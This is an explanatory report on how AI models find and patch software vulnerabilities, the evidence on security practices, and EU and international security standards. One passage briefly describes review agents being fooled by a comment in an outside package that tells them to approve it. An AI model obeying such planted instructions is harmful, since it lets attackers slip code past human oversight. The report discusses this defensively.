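Symbolic execution used to require a lot of manual preparation, because somebody had to write down what each function should do and build an imitation of the database it depends on. In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 do this work for 11 Python web applications. The tool they used, CrossHair, could run 4.5 percent of the selected functions without the preparation and 81 percent with it.

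The researchers compared this combined method with having the same model simply inspect the code. They counted a bug only if a test reproduced it in the unmodified application.

| | Bugs reproduced |
|---|---|
| Combined method | 1,050 |
| Inspection only | 1,824 |
| Found by the combined method but missed by inspection | 312 |
| Found by inspection but missed by the combined method | 1,086 |

Inspection found more bugs than the combined method and cost less. It was better at spotting wrong results, while the combined method mostly found crashes on unusual input. In the chat program Zulip, for example, the solver tried a 108-character password. Zulip set no limit on password length, but the library that rates password strength stops with an error above 100 characters, so the server failed. The combined method found 312 bugs that inspection missed. The model noticed 239 of them during preparation,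 while describing what each function should do, and CrossHair found the other 73.

Most of these bugs were not security problems. The model rated 689 of the combined method's 1,050 bugs as low in severity and one as critical. One of the researchers reviewed 50 bugs from each method without knowing which method had found them, and judged 72 percent of the combined method's bugs and 70 percent of the others to be real. Even a reproducible failure may therefore be intended behaviour, or something no user could trigger.

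### When more than 80 agents were wrong

False positives can remain even when many agents check one another's work. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL in which more than 80 agents endorsed a vulnerability that did not exist, including all ten assigned specifically to review it.

The supposed flaw was a *padding oracle*, which lets an attacker alter an encrypted message many times and learn from the program's responses whether each version decrypts to correctly formatted data. With enough responses, the attacker can recover the original message. The agents reasoned that OpenSSL would respond differently when the format was correct, because it would then have recovered the real key. But an altered message yields a wrong key even when it decrypts to correctly formatted data, and that key fails the next check in the same way as badly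 formatted data.

Another agent that had not seen the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would learn nothing from them. This test was stronger evidence than all the endorsements, because the endorsing agents had shared a mistaken assumption and their agreement added almost no information.

Agents can also unanimously reject a real vulnerability. They dismissed an overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. Agarwal overrode them after an agent with a different task found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it, and the flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-41254.

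Agarwal now requires a test before any security report goes out, and has a model from another company criticise what remains. Over 31 days, his reviews rejected about 79 percent of some 171 candidates. The work led to four CVEs and cost about $250 in subscriptions, not counting his own time. He did not measure how many real vulnerabilities the reviews wrongly rejected, and he ran the project alone, so it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of his skill. Maintainers have good reason to want such filtering, since according to Agarwal, curl closed its reward programme after AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent.

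### Patches that stop the crash and break the program

If repairs are the bottleneck, AI models could write those too, but it is hard to tell whether a patch is right. Suppose a model repairs the tensor overflow described earlier by rejecting every tensor with more than 65,535 rows. The attack file would no longer crash the program, so an automatic check would pass the patch. But the program would also reject a harmless tensor with 70,000 rows and one column, and a tensor with too many columns could still overflow the unchecked multiplication.

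Diecks reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that researchers reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that between 20 and 40 percent were wrong despite having passed all automated validation. Selecting the most promising patch from several systems gave results at least as good as the best single system, but did not eliminate wrong patches.

*SoK* (2026), a study of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, describes a patch to an image program that produced wrong colours at the edges because it mishandled neighbouring pixels that the conversion depended on. Other patches changed the code that called a faulty memory function but not the function itself, so any other caller could still trigger the error. For two of the simpler systems in the study, 20 of 53 and 26 of 57 accepted patches were wrong.

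Better automatic checks catch some of this. *PatchBench* (2026) also compares the patched program's output on harmless inputs. On average, 95.7 percent of patches passed a check for new memory errors, but only 75.5 percent left the program in the correct state, and 63.4 percent passed all the behavioural checks. A company that lets a model write patches should therefore test for normal behaviour as well as for the attack, and have somebody who understands the code read the change.

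### How much do the models miss?

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by the security company Echo. Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the same code from three widely used open-source projects, with the same harness and validation process. The models produced 446 findings in total. Echo removed repeats, false positives and findings about unreachable code or documented behaviour, which left 121 distinct issues.

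| Models that found the issue | Issues |
|---|---|
| One | 100 |
| Two | 20 |
| All three | 1 |

The models also disagreed on severity. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not count it as a vulnerability because the project's documentation described the behaviour. Echo's own tests indicated low severity. Price was a poor guide to coverage. The search cost about $303 with Mythos and $22 with GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.3 found issues that the other two models missed.

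Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, since the same model also finds different defects from one run to the next. Across Momeu and Sen's repeated audits of one library, 15 of the 51 previously unknown defects turned up in only one audit. Several cheap audits, preferably with different models, are likely to find more defects than a single one.

The small overlap also suggests that all three models missed a lot. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals caught in a few traps. If most species turn up in only one trap, many others have probably escaped them all. The Chao2 estimator turns this idea into a formula:

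estimated total = S + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

Here S is the number of species observed, m is the number of traps, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of species that turned up in exactly one and exactly two traps. With models in place of traps and issues in place of species, Echo's results give

121 + (2/3) × 100²/(2 × 20) ≈ 288

About 167 issues would then remain undiscovered. This estimate is the writer's own calculation, not Echo's, and it depends on several assumptions:

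- All 121 issues are real, and Echo recognised every repeat. If 30 of the 100 issues found by one model were false, the estimate would drop to about 173.
- The models search independently. If similar training gives them the same blind spots, the true total is higher. If each concentrates on different kinds of fault, it is probably lower.
- Each issue had some chance of being found. The formula leaves out any that models like these cannot recognise at all.

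The sample of three models and three projects is also very small, so 288 suggests that a good deal remained but is not a reliable count.

The flaws defenders miss matter more because attackers have the same models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). An attacker who uses a different model from the defender may well find flaws that the defender's model missed.

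### Can agents replace human reviewers?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people no longer need to review routine code changes, because agents can find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team at lower cost. He also cites research at Microsoft which found that reviewers seldom catch deep errors, although developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on reviews.

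Monperrus's most persuasive argument is that models can write code faster than people can read it, so if every change needs a human reviewer, either the queue grows or reviewers approve changes they have not understood. He would have independent agents review the code, and bring in people when an agent's confidence is low or the risk is high. He would also keep human approval for new architecture and for regulated code, where a named person must be accountable.

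He acknowledges that an agent may silently approve a defect, and that a model may overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing code. He proposes requiring approval from several agents, ideally built on different models. Echo's results support using different models, since each model found issues the others missed. But if any agent can block a change, somebody has to decide which objections are justified, and Antaeus shows that many can be unjustified. Even if all the agents approve, they may share a false assumption, as happened with OpenSSL.

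Monperrus presents no new experiment, and much of his evidence is about how well agents complete programming tasks, which reveals little about the vulnerabilities they overlook. The review of 630 patches is more direct evidence against removing people, because the errors it found had passed every automated check. Agarwal automated most of his own process but still considers human judgement essential for overriding wrong rejections and improving the method.

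For the staff assistant, it would be reasonable to have agents review every change and to require a person to read any change to the code that checks access rights or sends email. The agents are also exposed to prompt injection, for example through a comment in an outside package that contains an instruction to approve it, so their approval alone should not be enough to release the code.

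## Do these practices reduce vulnerabilities?

Audits of AI software clearly find vulnerabilities. There is good evidence that some design choices leave fewer vulnerabilities in the finished product, weaker evidence that audits do, and almost no direct evidence that either reduces successful attacks. People often treat finding vulnerabilities, reducing them and preventing attacks as one claim, but each needs different evidence.

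| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The practice finds vulnerabilities | Findings that someone other than the finder has confirmed | Plenty, from audits by people and by AI models |
| The product has fewer vulnerabilities afterwards | Similar products built with and without the practice, then searched equally hard | Small experiments, and Android's long record for one type of vulnerability |
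| Attackers succeed less often | Records of break-ins at comparable organisations with and without the practice | Very little |

An audit reduces vulnerabilities only if someone fixes the ones it finds. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them. Fixing vulnerabilities may not stop attacks either, because an attacker needs only one. If an audit removes 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in the staff assistant but the mail account has an easily guessed password, an attacker can still get in through that account. Data on attacks are also scarce, because companies seldom disclose break-ins and cannot count the attacks that a sound design prevented.

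### Giving a coding agent the requirements first

Coding agents make it easier to test security by design, because the same model can write the same program once with security requirements and once without. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports such an experiment. Before the model wrote any code, a program selected task-relevant requirements from a security manual. The requirements were general, such as "validate external input", and came without example code. The selection program had access to the task but not the tests.

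The experiment used two benchmarks. DualGauge consists of short Python tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote solutions to 59 of them in each condition. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the results of the security tests. BaxBench tasks require complete web applications, which the benchmark runs and attacks with real exploits. In the main BaxBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 applications in each condition.

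| Result | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passed all security tests | 26 of 59 (44%) | 46 of 59 (78%) |
| DualGauge: passed all functional tests | 25 of 59 (42%) | 20 of 59 (34%) |
| DualGauge: passed all tests of both kinds | 12 of 59 (20%) | 18 of 59 (31%) |
| BaxBench: worked correctly | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| BaxBench: worked correctly and resisted every exploit | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |
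| BaxBench: resisted every exploit, as a share of those that worked | 65% | 86% |

The security gain on DualGauge is 34 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 19 to 48), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise from 65 to 86 percent on BaxBench is much weaker evidence, because it came mainly from five fewer applications working. The number of working, secure applications rose by only one. In two further BaxBench runs, in which an agent wrote the code, the percentage also rose, but the number of working, secure applications fell slightly.

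Before the experiment, Farinha chose whether code was both secure and working as the main measure for DualGauge. This measure did not improve significantly on either benchmark. Farinha attributes this mostly to tests that penalise strict code. In one task, the application rejected login requests containing unknown fields, as required, but the test's login request contained one. Other tests used the password "pass1", which the stricter code rejected as too short. Four of the six tasks lost in the main BaxBench run failed for similar reasons, and the other two contained programming errors. A company might welcome such strictness, or might find that it prevents users from logging in.

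Using a language model, GPT-4o, as judge adds some doubt to the DualGauge result. In two tasks the code did not run as the test intended, but GPT-4o read it and passed it on every security test. Comments in 42 of the 59 solutions written with requirements also cited requirement numbers, which showed the judge which condition it was grading. Such a comment was the stated reason for a pass in only two of 371 verdicts, but Farinha did not check the judge's passes for leniency. He also wrote the security manual and classified the failures himself.

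BaxBench tests applications by running exploits, which avoids the problem of relying on a judge. It could assess 17 applications both with and without the requirements. Four were insecure only without the requirements, and none were insecure only with them. The difference is in the same direction as in DualGauge, but it could be due to chance.

### Code written without security guidance

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, regularly tests the code that models write when nobody mentions security. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), published in July, reports an average pass rate of 56 percent across four rounds of testing and more than 100 models, with the other solutions, about 44 percent, containing a vulnerability. The July round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

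In October, Veracode (2026) reported that the average pass rate had risen to 62 percent, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol had tied for first at 73 percent. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) compared the pass rates for the four types of flaw in the test.

| Type of flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (user input that becomes part of a database command) | 83% | 83.7% |
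| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (user input that can forge entries in a log file) | 12% | 12.6% |

These changes are too small to explain a six-point rise. The four October figures average 50.4 percent, and Vonk could not reconcile them with the 62 percent in the headline. Some tasks may count for more than others, but Veracode did not explain the weighting. It also tested 18 models in October, so the average may have risen partly because stronger models were added.

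Veracode's reports also disagree about the previous high score. The October release gives it as 68 percent, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72 percent for GPT-5 Mini the year before. Veracode sells scanners, so it benefits when models score badly. The low scores may still be accurate, but a change of a few points between rounds deserves little weight.

The low scores may partly reflect missing instructions. Farinha distinguishes between a model that cannot write secure code and one that has not been told which security properties a task requires. Vonk expects instructions to help less with log injection, because the model would have to follow user input through an entire application. In the DualGauge tasks, however, stating the requirements raised the number of log-injection tests passed from none to all nine. Nine tests on short programs, graded by a language model, are too little evidence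 to draw conclusions about large applications, but they suggest that some of these failures are easy to prevent.

Developers who build the staff assistant with a coding agent could give the agent the requirements from the threat model before it writes any code. They would then need to test ordinary use as carefully as security, because the stricter code in Farinha's experiment failed more functional tests.

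### Android's move to memory-safe languages

Google's Android provides the best long-run evidence that a design choice can reduce vulnerabilities. Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, while leaving most of the old C and C++ code in place.

Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 (Google, 2022). Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on a count of 27 by September. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and in 2025 it dropped below 20 percent for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

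It may seem odd that this worked while most of the code was still in unsafe languages. The explanation is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix those in old code. Google models this as exponential decay. If vulnerabilities last *L* years on average, the share still present after *t* years is

e<sup>−t/L</sup>

Google's simulation used an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years. At that rate, five-year-old code has e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14 percent, of the vulnerability density it had when new. So if developers stop adding memory errors, the total falls quickly even if nobody rewrites the old code.

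This evidence is strong because it covers the same product over seven years, the count fell as well as the share, and the decline matches what the decay model predicts. Vander Stoep also compares languages within Android, estimating about 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, against a historical figure of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust estimate rests on a single vulnerability in about 5 million lines, which the team fixed before release. Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its faults. But even if it contains ten more vulnerabilities, the density would only be about 2 per million lines.

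The Android results, however, did not come from a controlled experiment. Google cautioned that correlation does not necessarily mean causation, and the team was also making its older code safer during the same years. The vulnerability count rose slightly in 2023, when Google received an unusually large number of reports.

The figures also show the limits of choosing a memory-safe language. Dividing the counts of memory errors by their shares of the total gives roughly 293 Android vulnerabilities of all types in 2019 and 150 in 2024. Vulnerabilities other than memory errors therefore rose from about 70 to about 114. Growth in the code or more thorough searching could explain the rise, but a memory-safe language would not have prevented it, because a program in any language can omit a permission check. Other researchers compared nine versions of one web application in three languages and found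 no relationship between the language and the number of vulnerabilities.

Google's result is directly relevant to inference software written in C and C++, such as llama.cpp and ExecuTorch, but not to the behaviour of a model. A compiler can reject a whole class of memory errors because the rules for using memory are exact, but nobody has an equally exact rule for making a model follow an instruction from an employee and ignore the same instruction in a CV. The decay argument also fails for models, because a company that switches to a new model replaces all the weights at once and keeps no older part that has become safer with age.

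Fewer memory errors probably also mean fewer successful attacks on Android. Google says these vulnerabilities tend to be more severe than others and attackers are more likely to exploit them. But this is an inference from the type of vulnerability, and Google gave no count of break-ins to support it.

### Thirty reviewers and one web application

Controlled studies of human review mostly measure how many planted or known vulnerabilities reviewers find. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request.

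None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. A clean report from one reviewer is therefore weak evidence that code is safe. However, the developers were not a specialist audit team and the application was small, so we can infer little from this result about how much a firm such as Trail of Bits would miss.

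Later research suggests that reviewers find more vulnerabilities when they know what to look for. In an online experiment with 146 participants, many developers who had overlooked a well-known type of vulnerability found it after the researchers warned them that it was there. Reviewers also did better when the code made the possible attack easier to see. Both results favour giving reviewers a threat model before they start. But 60 participants could not find the vulnerability even after the warning.

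In a comparison of four methods on one open-source medical-records system, static analysis found the most vulnerabilities, but unscripted manual testing of the running system found more severe ones.

These experiments end when the reviewers report their findings, so they do not measure how secure the product is later. Research on open-source projects has linked code review, including automated review services, to fewer reported problems, but the projects were not randomly assigned to use it. Projects with mandatory review also still publish many CVEs.

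An audit with a re-check provides more direct evidence, though only for one version of one product. ExecuTorch's auditors confirmed that the developers had resolved 37 of the 42 findings, so the code had fewer vulnerabilities than before, unless the fixes introduced as many new ones. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remained, or whether attackers would have found the 37.

### Does a late fix cost 100 times more?

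Advocates of early security work often say that a fault costs up to 100 times more to fix late in a project than at the start. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* that nearly every citation for this idea led back to a 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, or related works. The book's data came from large systems of the 1970s, when some programmers still used punch cards. One later paper listed nine "studies" in support, but only one used data from real projects, and several others were fictitious examples.

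Menzies and colleagues then tested the idea on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time and recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers found no evidence that late fixes took consistently or substantially more effort.

This result has limits of its own:

- The analysis covers fixes made before delivery. It does not include the cost of sending a security update to thousands of users and persuading them to install it.
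- All the projects used the same development process, which includes regular reviews. Such a process may itself keep late fixes cheap. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed and promoted it.
- The defects were of all kinds, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation.

Menzies and colleagues also mention reports from IBM and Toshiba that, on large projects, fixes after delivery cost more than 100 times as much as earlier fixes. Neither company's raw data are available, so nobody can check the ratio.

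A company therefore shouldn't put a fixed multiplier in its business case. How much more a later fix costs probably depends on the fault. Adding the missing check on a tensor's size takes a few lines of code at any stage, but moving the staff assistant's mail password into a separate service means redesigning how the parts communicate. A better argument for early work, regardless of repair costs, is that attackers cannot use a vulnerability that never reached the product.

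### Why audited projects are hard to compare with others

It is hard to measure the effect of audits by comparing the CVE counts of audited and unaudited projects, mainly because the two groups differ in other ways. Projects usually get an audit because they are popular, have a sponsor, or have maintainers who care about security, and such projects might have improved anyway. Some commission an audit after an unusually bad year, and their CVE counts would probably have fallen the next year without one.

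Scrutiny also raises the number of known vulnerabilities. Suppose two projects each contain 100 vulnerabilities. Auditors find 40 in one, and its developers fix and publish them all, while nobody examines the other. The public catalogue then lists 40 for the safer project and none for the more dangerous one. In the review of 25 projects, the twelve without CVEs may likewise have gone unexamined.

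Vulnerability counts can also swing widely for a single product. Google's monthly Android updates fixed 25 vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and more than 200 in November (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Android is very unlikely to have become eight times less safe in a month. AI models are likely to make such comparisons even harder, because a product that is getting safer can collect more CVEs every year if methods for finding vulnerabilities improve faster than the code.

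This problem affects the long-run Android data less than it would affect a plain count, because the data measure memory errors as a share of all vulnerabilities. That share fell by more than half. More searching of every kind would uncover more vulnerabilities of all types and leave the share about the same, and more searching for memory errors in particular would raise it.

A fair test of audits would have to select the projects to be audited at random. The same people would then search audited and unaudited products for vulnerabilities, with the same tools and for the same length of time, without knowing which products had been audited.

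## What do standards and laws require?

Guidelines are voluntary, and formal standards are binding only if a contract or a law requires them. Laws are always binding, and breaking them can lead to fines. None of the texts below flatly requires an ordinary company to have its AI system's source code audited, though an EU law for financial firms comes close. Most require secure design and testing in general terms and leave the method to the organisation.

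| Text | Force | Who it covers | Design | Code | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and British guidelines, 2023 | Voluntary | Mainly providers of AI systems | Threat model, secure defaults | Secure coding practices | Security evaluation before release |
| NIST SP 800-218A, 2024 | Voluntary | Producers and buyers of models and systems | Review by somebody outside the design team | Review by people, tools or both | Testing, repeated after retraining |
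| ETSI EN 304 223, 2025 | Formal standard | Developers, operators, data custodians | Must withstand attacks | Training in secure coding, no review | Before release and before use |
| EU AI Act | Law | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Appropriate level of security | No method prescribed | Before sale or first use |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Security in proportion to risk | No method prescribed | Regular tests and reviews |

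### Voluntary guidance

The guidelines that CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 cover four stages of an AI system's life cycle: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Under the guidelines, providers should model the threats, make the safest settings the default and, where possible, write code in languages that rule out known classes of vulnerability. They should also treat a downloaded model file as untrusted code and open it in isolation, and release a system only after a security evaluation, such as red teaming. A company can compare its practices with the guidelines, but they contain no formal pass-or-fail test.

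The NIST guidance by Booth and colleagues is more detailed but covers less of a system's life. It adds AI material to version 1.1 of NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a general catalogue of practices, and gives each task a high, medium or low priority. These are the tasks closest to an audit:

- **Design review (high).** A qualified person who did not work on the design checks it against the security requirements, with help from automated tools.
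- **Code review (medium, then high).** The organisation first decides whether people, tools or both will examine the code. It then carries out the review and triages what it finds. This applies to AI-written code too.
- **Testing (high).** The organisation tests its models as well as its code, and tests a model again after retraining it or adding a data source.
- **Later checks (medium).** It keeps looking for vulnerabilities that earlier checks missed, partly through periodic audits of its models.

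Booth and colleagues also added a practice on training data that the general framework lacks. Before training, an organisation should check the data for signs of poisoning and tampering. It should also record where the data came from and which parts have no known origin. For the staff assistant, the check could mean searching the help-desk records for answers that suddenly give a new account number.

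Some of the priorities fit poorly with the evidence. Unsafe model loading is one of the most common vulnerabilities in AI software, yet safe file formats appear only as something to consider, under a low-priority task. Scanning every model for backdoors is a recommendation under a high-priority task, although no scanner can do that reliably. However, Booth and colleagues call their work a starting point rather than a checklist, and expect organisations to set their own priorities.

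The NIST guidance excludes deployment and operation, so it does not cover how the company runs the assistant's live mail account. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of control overlays for AI that would cover this. The planned overlays adapt its catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53) for generative AI, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In December 2025, NIST also published a draft of version 1.2 of the general framework.

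### What "shall" and "should" mean in the ETSI standard

ETSI's standard has 13 principles in five phases: four on design, five on development, one on deployment, two on maintenance, and one on the end of a system's life. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company that skips a recommendation can still claim to conform.

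| Subject | Who | Operative words | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure coding | Organisations | "provide developers with training in secure coding" | Shall |
| Design | Developers and operators | "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure" | Shall |
| Permissions on other systems | Developers and operators | "only provided as required for functionality" | Shall |
| Testing before release | Developers | "tested as part of a security assessment process" | Shall |
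| Testing before use | Operators | "conduct testing prior to the system being deployed" | Shall |
| Choice of testers | Developers and operators | "use independent security testers" | Should |
| Retesting after a major update | Developers | "undertake a new security testing and evaluation process" | Should |

The company with the staff assistant is a developer because it fine-tuned the model, and an operator because it runs the system, so both sets of duties apply.

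No provision requires anyone to review source code. The company could train its developers, test the assistant before launch and conform to the standard without anyone reading the function that searches documents with an administrator's rights. A good test might reveal that fault, but the standard does not specify what the tests must cover.

Retesting after an update is only recommended, which seems too weak for AI systems. Another provision partly makes up for this by stating that developers and operators "shall" repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use. A company that switches to a newer model therefore has to evaluate it, but one that rewrites its system prompt may not have to retest.

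No assistant that reads strangers' CVs could meet the duty to withstand attacks if it were taken literally. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk whatever controls people apply, so an assessor has to judge how much resistance is enough.

Conforming to ETSI's standard also does not establish that a system complies with the EU AI Act. Only *harmonised standards*, which the European Commission requests and the EU lists in its Official Journal, create a legal presumption of compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

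### A draft for frontier developers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter rules for the few companies that train the most capable models. It is a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force, and nobody has to follow it. It assumes an attacker with the resources of a major state, equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

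The draft places the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas of a network that has no outside connections. Only approved code that developers have tested and signed may run there. The connection out of each enclave has a physical speed limit, so an attacker who defeats every other safeguard still cannot copy the weights out quickly. At one megabit per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to copy.

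Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare. They acknowledge that current AI chips lack some of the necessary features, and that nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker. Very little of this would suit the company with the staff assistant, because anyone can download the assistant's original model.

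### The two European laws

The AI Act's main security duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These are either AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I), or systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An assistant that answers questions about leave would probably not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the company intended recruiters to use it to filter or evaluate applicants. The company would then count as the provider, even though it built the assistant for its own staff.

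Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. A system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article covers much of what a source-code audit misses, but it doesn't set a specific threshold that systems must meet.

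These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other parts of the AI Act, including authorities' powers of inspection |
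| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting duties |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in Annex I |

A system in use before the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore launch a recruitment assistant in November 2027 without complying with Article 15 at first. Replacing the model might well end the exemption.

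The amended Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. Developers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. For a recruitment assistant, the company would need an agreement with the model's producer, even if the model is free, but not with the developers of its inference server. A producer that has never heard of the company may not want to sign, which could limit the company's choice of models.

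The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU, with or without AI. Manufacturers must assess the risks, design the product accordingly, and ship it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must list its components, test and review its security regularly, and fix vulnerabilities without delay for as long as they support the product, usually at least five years. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These deadlines do not apply to a vulnerability that a scanner finds but nobody has exploited.

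The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap, so the EU lets one assessment serve both. A high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection that Article 15 requires. The manufacturer therefore avoids a second procedure but still has to deal with threats such as data poisoning. A company that builds an assistant only for its own staff cannot use this route, because it does not sell a product and so the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply.

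Banks, insurers and similar financial firms must also follow the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Its examples of appropriate security tests include source-code reviews "where feasible". All but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. A bank that used an AI assistant for such a function would need a good reason not to review the assistant's source code.

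### When may a regulator read the source code?

Article 74(13) of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) gives national market surveillance authorities access to a high-risk system's source code if they make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. They must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and they must have exhausted the tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. They must keep what they obtain confidential.

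Reading code is therefore a last resort. An authority might suspect, for example, that a recruitment assistant shows recruiters files they have no right to see. It could log in with a test account and request those files. If they appear, the authority has confirmed its suspicion without reading the code. If they do not, but former employees describe a hidden command that unlocks them, the authority would have a much stronger case for reading the code.

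The AI Act has separate provisions for behaviour hidden in the model's weights. Authorities can examine the training and testing data. The independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems can get access to the trained model and its parameters, again as a last resort, although even this access may not reveal a backdoor.

The Digital Omnibus gave the same power over source code to the Commission's AI Office. The office supervises most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can request code informally or demand it through a binding decision, appoint outside auditors, and fine a company that refuses. Article 74 has applied since August 2026, but the requirements that would justify reading the code do not apply until December 2027, so regulators are unlikely to use the power much before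 then.

### Trade agreements that protect source code

Several trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code from foreign companies. Negotiators wanted to stop states from making disclosure a condition of entering a market, because the code could reach local competitors. The 2020 trade agreement between the EU and Britain contains such a ban. Without exceptions, the ban would prevent a French authority from using Article 74(13) to demand source code from a British provider.

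The exceptions therefore determine what a regulator may do. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a particularly clear exception, which lets a regulator require source code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The EU is not a party to that agreement, but Article 74(13) would fit the exception well, since it requires a reasoned request about one system and keeps the code confidential. The EU's agreement with Britain instead has exceptions for court orders, competition cases and some regulatory requirements, so a provider could dispute whether a particular request falls within them.

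Supporters of these bans say that they protect trade secrets and that every extra copy of the code is another that attackers could steal. Critics worry that the bans could block audits that do not start from a suspicion. A law that required every provider to submit its code before sale, or allowed random inspections, would be much harder to defend as a "specific investigation". In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for a source-code ban in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies. It is unclear whether these bans protect model weights, which are neither source code nor an algorithm in the usual technical sense.

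### Security or paperwork?

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only bought time. In the amending regulation, the European Union acknowledges that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, but it mainly blames late standards and slow national authorities. It maintains that the changes do not reduce protection. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the burden comes from the Act's requirements or from the way governments introduced them. Neither offers evidence about how many vulnerabilities the requirements prevent.

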